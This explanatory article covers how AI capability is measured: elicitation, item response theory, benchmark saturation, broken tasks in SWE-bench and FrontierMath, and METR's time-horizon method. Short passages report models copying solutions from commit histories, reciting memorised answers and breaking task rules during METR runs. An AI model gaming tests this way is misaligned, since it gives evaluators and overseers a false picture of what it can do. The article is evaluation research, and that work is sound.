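# Limits of AI capability and limits of measurement

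## What does it mean to say that an AI system has reached a limit?

AI capability evaluation is the study of what AI systems can and cannot do. Researchers give a system tasks, score its output and draw conclusions about its abilities. Most of the systems they now test are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of text, or agents, which are language models with added software that lets them run code, search the web or edit files. Researchers borrow tools from psychometrics (the measurement of people's mental abilities), cognitive science and the philosophy of what it means to be able to do something.

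Much of what people want to know about AI concerns its limits. A developer who releases a model on the ground that it cannot help anyone build a weapon relies on a limit, as does a forecaster who expects progress to level off or a critic who holds that language models will never do original science. The evidence usually starts with a score that has stopped rising, which can have many causes. The model may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it too little time, the wrong tools, or questions with mistakes in the answer key.

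### The basic terms

A system's *capability* is what it can do under the best conditions available, while its *performance* is what it did in a given test, with given instructions, tools and budget. Cognitive scientists have used a version of this distinction since the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence from performance in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with a student who passes by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. The same paper observes that researchers who study language models nearly always question whether a good score reflects real capability, but accept a bad score as evidence that the capability is missing.

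Evaluators can observe only a system's performance, not its capability. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) stresses that they have to infer capability from many performances on varied tasks. Each task draws on several abilities at once.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Its builders must decide what counts as having the ability in question. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, show how much that choice matters with an imaginary man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the testers give him only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his score is evidence of his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

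The *harness* is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act during a test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model together. Testers also set a budget, usually in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full capability, through instructions, tools, training or more computing time. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line, and picking the best of several candidate answers. The paper cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as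 much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

A *lower bound* on capability is a level that a system has been shown to reach. An *upper bound* is a level that it has been shown not to exceed. Usage varies. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses "upper bound" for the best that an agent achieves when people clear incidental obstacles out of its way. By the definitions above, that is a lower bound, because the agent might do better still.

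### Success and failure do not weigh the same

Completing a task shows that a system can do it, but failing shows only that the system did not do it under those conditions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) build their account of testing on this asymmetry in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything the model can do. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of cases on one class of flaw, the buffer overflow. When a later research project, Project Naptime, put the same model into a new harness, the model succeeded in 71% of cases on a single attempt and in 100% with several attempts. Treating the 5% as an upper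 limit would have understated the model's ability by a factor of twenty.

The asymmetry follows from the meaning of "can". Harding and Sharadin set out what they take to be the working definition among machine learning researchers. Write M for a model, T for a kind of task and B for a set of conditions, such as the prompt, the tools and the way of sampling answers:

M can do T if and only if there is some B under which M reliably succeeds at T.

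A tester can show that an AI system is able to do a task by finding one setup in which it succeeds, but showing that it can't requires ruling out every setup, including prompts and tools that nobody has thought of yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that performance depends so heavily on the prompt and examples used that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a given dangerous task.

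Success shows that a system has an ability only if the system succeeds reliably and in the right way. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. Given enough tries, it will print the right answer to any question, but it has no meaningful abilities. They also describe a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without doing any addition. Similar problems occur in practice. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of logical inference largely by following crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. GPT-4 had largely memorised one well-known set of questions about cause and effect. To detect such cases, Harding and Sharadin propose checking that the answer changes when a relevant detail does (24 for 23) but not when an irrelevant one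 does ("the sum of" for the plus sign).

How much a single success proves depends on how likely it would have been without the ability. One right answer to a question with four options proves almost nothing. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable human intervention, but it could not have succeeded by guessing. As the researchers point out, one such success shows that the task is feasible but not how often a typical attempt would work.

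METR's *autonomy evals guide*, from a research group that measures what AI agents can do on their own, warns that testers can also overestimate a model by wrongly dismissing its failures as spurious. Failures are therefore some evidence that a capability is missing, and the evidence is stronger when they persist across many prompts, harnesses and budgets. Barnett and Thiergart are right that such failures never prove a capability is missing. Their stronger claim, that evaluations give no strong evidence of missing capabilities, is harder to accept when testers have varied the conditions widely and the score has not changed.

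### Four things that a limit may be

**A limit of the test** lies in the tasks or the scoring. According to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark from 2020, contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is most likely broken. Saturation, in which the best models score so close to a benchmark's maximum that testers can no longer tell them apart, is also a limit of the test.

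**A limit of elicitation** comes from how the testers ran the model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the example of "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Sometimes the obstacle is only the form of the answer. A model without training in conversation may be unable to reply in the way a test requires, yet the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show the relevant competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for one test of reasoning about false beliefs.

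A **method limit** applies to one way of building systems and might not apply to another. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which researchers can bring out of a finished model by prompting or steering it, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only by further training. A method limit is more fundamental than an absent capability because more training of the same sort would not supply what is missing.

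**An intrinsic limit** follows from physics, mathematics or the information available, and applies to a system of any design. For example, no system can correctly predict more than half of fair coin tosses in the long run if nothing it can observe bears on how they will land.

A hypothetical example shows how the four kinds of limit differ. Suppose a benchmark consists of 200 tile puzzles. A model solves 60 of them, or 30%, and its next two versions do about as well. The scoring program may be rejecting correct answers to the other 140 because it requires a format that the instructions don't mention (a limit of the test). The budget may run out before the model can finish the longer puzzles (a limit of elicitation). Models of this design may lose track of the board after about twenty moves, however long they work (a method limit). Or the 140 puzzles may require predicting which of a thousand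 patterns a random draw will produce after the solver has answered, so that nobody could do better than guess (an intrinsic limit). All four explanations are consistent with the 30% score, but each calls for a different response.

| Cause of the 30% | Testers write new puzzles of the same kind and check the scoring | Testers raise the budget tenfold and improve the harness | Engineers build a system of another design |
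|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of the test | The same model's score jumps | Little or no change | It sticks near 30% too, until someone repairs the scoring |
| Limit of elicitation | No change at the old budget | The score climbs as the model finishes longer puzzles | It gains only if it needs fewer tokens or less help |
| Method limit | No change | Perhaps a small gain, then a flat line | The score can rise well above 30% |
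| Intrinsic limit | No change | No change | No change |

A puzzle about a future random draw is a bad way to rank models. But removing the draw would change the question, whereas repairing the format error does not.

In practice, the table is easier to apply when a change raises the score than when it doesn't. If the score rises when the testers increase the budget, the limit was one of elicitation. If it stays at 30%, the limit may be deeper, or the testers may have spent the tokens badly and left out the one tool that would have helped. Similarly, if a new kind of system solves the puzzles, the old limit belonged to the method, but if ten new designs all fail, an eleventh might still succeed. Establishing an intrinsic limit requires an argument from physics, mathematics or information, because failures alone cannot establish one. Low scores on real benchmarks can also have several causes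 at once, such as faulty questions, runs that stop too early and puzzles that are beyond the model.

The border between elicitation and method is also not sharp. Suppose that the testers connect the model to a program that searches through sequences of moves, and the pair solves 190 puzzles. One could say that the model had the capability all along, or that the testers built a new system. Harding and Sharadin treat this as a matter of convention. They count simple surrounding software as part of the test conditions, and suggest calling the combination a new model once the software becomes especially complex. The label hardly matters to someone worried about misuse, because anyone who can attach the search program can get the 190 solutions.

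### Two opposed claims, and one between them

One view is that the known ceilings on AI capability reflect our instruments and theories. In its strongest form, the view is that nobody has ever observed a ceiling on capability, only scores from particular tests, harnesses and budgets. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that nobody can infer ability from a score without first assuming some theory of what ability at that task consists in. Theoretical ceilings also depend on assumptions, in their case about how the system works and what help it may use. On this view, a ceiling moves if the instrument changes or the assumption turns out to be false. People who hold this view can accept that capability has limits, as long as they think the known ceilings are poor evidence of where those limits lie.

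The opposing view is that some limits are real and near. Physics, mathematics and the available information bind every system, and no prompt can add a fact that the data do not contain. Current methods have further limits, which a better test would reveal more clearly but not remove. On this view, some tasks that people care about already lie close to such a limit, so flat scores on those tasks reflect a limit of capability rather than of measurement. Its defenders also object that some untried prompt or larger budget always exists, so anyone determined to call every limit an artefact will never have to concede. They think such a person should say in advance what would count as a real limit.

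An intermediate position is that the answer differs from task to task. AISI's experiments with larger budgets give it some support. When AISI let agents use ten million tokens instead of one million, performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing time helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. This makes a shortage of tokens an unlikely cause of the plateau on HealthBench. The scoring, the models and the medical questions all remain possible causes.

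## What happens to a score when a model outgrows its test?

When a model can solve nearly every task in a benchmark, its score has little room left to rise, however much the model improves. Item response theory lets evaluators work out how much the test still reveals at that point. Psychometricians developed this method for human exams. It estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the tasks together, from who solved what. In a common form of the theory, the chance that a test taker solves a task is

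P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Because ability and difficulty share a scale, researchers can compare models that took different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this idea to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

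### Why precision collapses near the ceiling

In a benchmark of 100 tasks, all with a = 1 and b = 0, each task contributes information equal to a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. The standard error of the ability estimate (the typical size of its error) is one divided by the square root of the total information. P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 1.

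| Ability θ | Expected score out of 100 | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 88 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 2.0 |

At θ = 0 each task contributes 0.25, or 25 in all, which gives the standard error of 0.2. At θ = 6 all 100 tasks together contribute about 0.25, so the standard error is ten times as large.

Near the ceiling, the estimate depends on a few failures. A model at θ = 4 fails about seven times as often as a model at θ = 6, a large difference to anyone who relies on it. But on this test the weaker model will fail about two tasks on average, and the stronger one will usually fail none. About one time in six, the weaker model will also get a perfect score.

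A perfect score gives no finite best estimate of ability. The probability of getting all 100 tasks right is P^100, which keeps rising as θ rises, so the ability that best explains the result is infinite. The model's actual ability is finite, but the test has no tasks hard enough to limit the estimate. The score does support a lower bound. A model at θ = 3.5 would get everything right about one time in twenty, so a perfect score rules out any lower ability at 95% confidence, but it is consistent with both θ = 4 and θ = 40.

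Adding more tasks of the same difficulty is an inefficient remedy. To bring the standard error at θ = 6 back down to 0.2, evaluators would need about ten thousand tasks of difficulty 0, or one hundred of difficulty 6. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which widens the range of abilities they can measure, but they still lose precision sharply for models above their hardest tasks. A test so hard that every model scores zero cannot rank them either.

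### How many benchmarks have reached this point

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures how common saturation is. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling that the results so far suggest. If the best models cluster well below that ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. The definition of saturation leaves out human scores because a benchmark on which models match people may still rank those models well.

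Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise in the scores. Write s₁ and s₅ for the two scores, as fractions, and m for the effective number of tasks:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the gap is much smaller than the noise. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. They set m to the square root of the actual number of tasks so a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results.

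That last choice can greatly change the index. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. Using the square root of 500, about 22, as the number of problems gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points and an index of 0.92. Using all 500 gives a standard error of 0.7 points and an index of 0.14, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this variation, the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label.

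Of the study's 60 text benchmarks, most of them drawn from the reports of large AI developers, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. "Nearly half" is a loose figure, given how much the labels move. The index also doesn't check the second half of the definition, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers keep adding new questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. That is stagnation by the study's own definition, so some of the 29 may be tests on which models are stuck rather than tests they have outgrown.

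Akhtar and colleagues then looked for features that delay saturation. Age and the number of tasks were the most consistent predictors. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. The effect of the number of tasks is partly built into the index, because adding tasks reduces noise, which lowers the index.

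Several popular safeguards made no reliable difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks that kept their questions private did no better than public ones, but the study included only four private benchmarks, far too few to show that secrecy is useless.

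Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One of the examples, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, now supports this finding less well. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this model scored 97.5% on the first version. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in a summary also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, cite that version as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough in model design can end.

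### Ceilings made by faulty tasks

Faulty questions like those in MMLU distort an ability estimate more than saturation does. Suppose 7 of the 100 tasks in the earlier example have a wrong answer key. A model that solves everything scores 93, so the formula gives an ability of 2.6 with a standard error of 0.4. This looks like a precise measurement of a model with room to improve, but every stronger model will get the same result. A perfect score would at least leave the estimate without an upper limit.

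SWE-bench Verified had such a ceiling. Each of its tasks describes a real bug or missing feature in a public Python software project. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests that will check its work. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 existing tasks and keeping 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

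OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 benchmark tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 82 of them (59.4%), the auditors found faults that made the task extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve. In most of these, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one test file imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution failed if it used another name.

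The auditors chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the 500. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest score a model could fairly earn would be about 84%, only three points above the record. The audit didn't cover 362 of the tasks, and even tasks that models pass can be faulty if their tests accept bad solutions.

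The models' training data had also included some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning correctly dated the parameter to around version 4.1 of the software. When the auditors probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce details of some official solutions from memory. Because bad tests lowered scores and memorized answers raised them, 80.9% was neither a lower nor an upper bound on a model's ability to program.

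OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a successor called SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the next day by an outside critic, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from it. The most common fault was that tests barely checked the requested feature. In one case, only a wrong answer could pass the tests, because the benchmark's builders had copied them from a version of the software that still had the bug.

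OpenAI reached a similar verdict in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, followed by two reviews of those 286. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. In the other, five engineers looked at each task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true share may be higher.

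Scores on SWE-bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, without levelling off at 70%. The best model passed 587 tasks, but by the lower count of broken tasks only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those had tests so weak that incomplete work passed. In others the model may have guessed what the hidden tests required, or found the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (logs of past code changes). Steadily rising scores are therefore no evidence that a benchmark is sound.

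### The life of FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians, maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems, two of them public. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 was about 5%, which is two or three problems.

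The early scores were rough. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a score of 2%, or one problem out of 48, for xAI's Grok 4. Network errors and timeouts had interrupted 8 of the 48 attempts, and Epoch generally had to mark those as wrong. In November 2025 Epoch raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly exceeding it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, plus or minus 6 points. In January 2026 Epoch discovered that its grading program had been rejecting correct answers to one problem, which five OpenAI entries on the leaderboard had solved, and that another problem was misstated.

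Those two problems were a small part of the trouble. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), published in June after the checking was finished, addresses errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which leaves 43. According to backlist's news digest *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch found that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same.

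QbitAI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September 2026, which matches solving 40 of the 41 private problems. It then solved the last remaining problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

The repairs explain only a small part of this rise. If no answer to the 19 faulty problems could have been marked right, the highest possible score before the repairs would have been 62%, and a model that scored 5% on the full set would have scored about 8% on the sound problems alone. Even if Grok 4 had solved every problem it lost to a network error, it would have reached only 19%. The larger token budget is harder to discount because Epoch reran only some models with it, so the first and last scores come from different conditions. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it,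 which is a reason for some caution about a record that an OpenAI model holds. But none of this comes close to explaining a rise of more than 90 points, most of which must be real improvement.

The size of the improvement is harder to establish. With only 41 private problems, even a perfect score would show only, at 95% confidence, that a model can solve at least 93% of similar problems. It would not show whether the model could solve much harder ones. Two models that scored 40 and 41 could be equally capable, or one could be much more capable than the other.

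### Are there enough people to write harder tasks?

Once models have outgrown a test, someone has to write a harder one and be sure of the answers. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the supply of people who can do this limits how well anyone can measure advanced AI. Write c for the capability of the best models, b for a task's difficulty as before, and z for how far the task has leaked into training data or become something developers optimise for, from 0 to 1. In their model, a task's power to tell the best models apart is

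d = φ(b − c)(1 − z)

where φ is any function that peaks at zero and falls away on both sides. The quantity P(1 − P) in item response theory behaves in the same way. As c rises, the easy tasks stop contributing and the useful part of the benchmark shrinks to its hardest tasks.

Few people can write tasks hard enough to replace the ones models have outgrown, according to Esposito and Zhang. A suitable author needs deep knowledge of a field, practised judgement that nobody can reduce to rules, and an understanding of how AI systems fail and how to design a test. Ten thousand ordinary annotators would not replace a hundred such people, because they would mostly produce easy and middling tasks. Esposito and Zhang assume that each step up in difficulty costs more than the last, so replacing outgrown tasks gets more and more expensive as models improve. Private producers also invest less in good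 benchmarks than society would want, because part of the benefit goes to regulators, customers and rival developers.

The evidence is pay data from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI systems, and covers more than a thousand lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals. On average, they earned 15 to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjustment for field, credentials and experience.

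This shows that harder evaluation work pays better, but it doesn't show that the cost rises faster and faster, as the argument assumes. A difference of 28 points is modest, and money could easily overcome a shortage of that size. The data also cover paid training and evaluation work in general, not benchmark writing in particular, and include no comparison over time to show whether the price of a useful task rises as models improve. micro1 also has a commercial interest in concluding that its experts are scarce and valuable.

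FrontierMath's history supports the argument better than the pay data do. Expert mathematicians wrote 50 problems that took specialists hours or days, and the set lasted 14 months. The durability of expert-written benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' study also supports the argument. But the FrontierMath audit shows that even elite authors sometimes write incorrect tasks, and much of the help in finding their mistakes came from AI. On SWE-bench Pro, the AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. People were still more thorough, and they made the final decisions in both audits. But checking tasks is a large part of a benchmark's cost, and it seems to get cheaper as models improve. Esposito and Zhang's cost model leaves out this effect.

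Their model also treats difficulty as a product of the question writer's expertise, which is often false. Anyone with a laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes and ask for the factors. The question takes a second to write and the answer takes a second to check, and no expert has to know how to solve it. People who write puzzles and programming tasks can often make them harder by making them larger. Some evaluators use unsolved problems, so they don't need a known answer. But these methods only work for some subjects. Factoring problems test factoring, and no one can produce a hard question about an unusual diagnosis or an unprecedented legal dispute by making an easy one longer. The shortage of experts is most serious in such fields, where it takes an expert even to recognise a good answer.

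Esposito and Zhang recommend that benchmark makers keep their current tasks secret and publish everything else, including who wrote the tasks and how they test for leaks. The finding that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones seems to weigh against secrecy, but it is based on only four private benchmarks. Models have recited solutions from SWE-bench Verified, which is stronger evidence in favour of secrecy. Keeping tasks secret protects them from leaking, but models can still become good enough to solve them. Measures that express difficulty in human working time, such as METR's time horizon, also need expert labour, because evaluators have to find skilled people and time them on longer and longer tasks.

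## Why did the time-horizon measure run out of range?

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of time. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Unlike a percentage score, a length of time has no maximum, which made the measure attractive as other benchmarks saturated. But by May 2026 it had stopped giving usable numbers for the strongest model, because METR had hardly any tasks long enough to make that model fail.

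### How METR gets a horizon from a set of tasks

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. People with suitable expertise first work through the tasks, most of which involve software, while METR records how long they take. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. Models then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model. Write t for the length of a task, h for the model's horizon and β for the steepness of the curve:

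P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the item response formula again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. METR bases difficulty on human working time instead of the models' results, so its horizons are in a unit anyone can understand. But this assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, by a fixed amount for each doubling of length. METR found that human time did predict success well. The models of early 2025 solved nearly all tasks that took people less than four minutes, and under a tenth of those that took more than about four hours. METR attributed this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

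When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is the natural logarithm of 4, which gives

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/β)

The gap between the two can be large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.59, a curve so shallow that halving the length of a task would raise the model's chance of success only from 50% to 60%.

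A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours. People often mistake this for the time the model works, which may be much shorter or longer. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks, though people also mistake it for the rate on each one. The model might solve half of the tasks every time and the other half never, or it might solve each task on half of its attempts. The horizon is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to someone who has one particular task to hand over.

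### The long end of the suite

Only tasks that a model fails can limit the estimate of h from above, and METR tried to add enough of them in January 2026. Its revision, Time Horizon 1.1, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate with the old suite and 2.3 times with the new one.

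The improvement lasted for about one generation of models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. But as Lee points out, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The table compares Opus 4.6 with the January results for earlier models.

| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | Confidence interval (hours) | Top of interval divided by bottom |
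|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5 to 66 | 13 |

The interval's factor of 13 is nearly four doublings. At one doubling every four months, a common estimate of the recent pace, that is about 15 months of progress. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote of these results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The ranking of the models is more certain than the intervals suggest, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks were in the suite, and all the models attempted largely the same ones. Opus 4.6 is very probably better than its predecessors, but it is much less clear whether its time horizon is two or ten times as long.

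Claude Mythos Preview followed in the spring. METR estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above that. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were longer than 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) repeats METR's caution that results at this level are noisy, but many people on social media treated 16 hours as a record rather than as the limit of what the suite could reliably measure.

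A rough calculation shows how little we can learn about such a model from the long tasks. Suppose the 5 longest tasks take 24 hours each, the other 26 long tasks take 12 hours each, and β is 1, so the formula becomes P = h / (h + t).

| 50% horizon | Expected successes on 31 long tasks |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 7.2 |
| 16 hours | 16.9 |
| 64 hours | 25.5 |
| 256 hours | 29.4 |
| 1,024 hours | 30.6 |

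Each row has four times the horizon of the one before. Going from 4 hours to 16 adds almost ten successes, while going from 256 to 1,024 adds only about one, so a few faulty tasks can greatly distort the estimate at long horizons. If two of the 31 tasks were impossible to pass, a model that could do all the others would score 29 and appear to have a horizon of a little under 256 hours. METR's actual intervals also reflect the need to estimate β and the fact that models tend to pass or fail related tasks together.

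The long end has a second weakness because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, one fewer than in the smaller suite it replaced, and used estimates for the rest. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel, and the average over 31 tasks is off by only about 13%. But if the estimators thought every long task would take twice as long as it really does, the errors don't cancel, and horizons in that range come out about twice as high as they should, however many tasks METR adds.

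The choice of tasks also affects the speed of progress that METR reports. Under the old suite, the horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023, and under the new one every 131 days. Switching suites raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one early version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it updated the suite without a rigid rule for selecting tasks, but it considers the new suite better.

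Changing the evaluation software made less difference. METR switched software at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both versions to separate the two effects. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, and o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old version and 78 with the new. On the enlarged suite, the three models METR compared had almost the same horizons with either version.

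### Three values for one model

In June 2026, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three incompatible results, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had broken the task's rules. METR did not consider these figures robust.

An evaluator can count a run of this kind as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and the choice can greatly change the measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts 31 twelve-hour tasks once each. It succeeds honestly at 20, fails honestly at 3 and breaks the rules in the other 8. With β = 1, the horizon is 12 hours multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures. Counting the 8 runs as failures gives about 22 hours, leaving them out gives 80, and counting them as successes gives 112. The spread is wide because a strong model has few honest failures, so the disputed runs can easily outnumber them.

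None of these choices recovers the model's capability, because a run that broke the rules doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly. Counting such runs as failures gives something close to a lower bound. That is the cautious choice for someone who wants to know what the model can be relied on to do, but the wrong one for a safety evaluator who fears that the model is more capable than it looks. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is too generous if models tend to break rules when they are stuck. Longer tasks would not settle how to score these runs, because that depends on what counts as success, not on how hard the tasks are.

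### What longer tasks would cost

The obvious repair is to add longer tasks and time people on them. Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on every task:

50 tasks × 32 hours × 2 people = 3,200 hours

One person working full time would need about a year and a half. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled work in a different study, which compared what AI agents and people spend to achieve the same improvement. At that rate, the timings would cost $480,000 if every attempt succeeded. METR averages only successful attempts, so if half failed after taking just as long, getting two successes per task would take about four attempts, and the total would be $960,000. Writing the tasks and checking them for faults would cost extra.

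That is a large sum for a nonprofit, though a small one for the companies whose models it tests. Over the longer term, the cost grows as fast as the horizon does. If the horizon doubles every four months, then a year later METR will need 256-hour tasks where it once needed 32-hour ones. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost $3.84 million, and each attempt would take more than six working weeks, during which the horizon would grow by almost a third. A rich enough evaluator could pay for this, but more money would not shorten the time a person needs to finish each task.

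Evaluators will probably rely increasingly on estimates of how long tasks take people. They can reduce the risk of this by also timing people on a few long tasks chosen at random, since even a small sample would expose a large error shared across the estimates.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on AI capabilities that could speed up AI research and development, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two additions to the suite: tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks, some of which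 depend on judgement.

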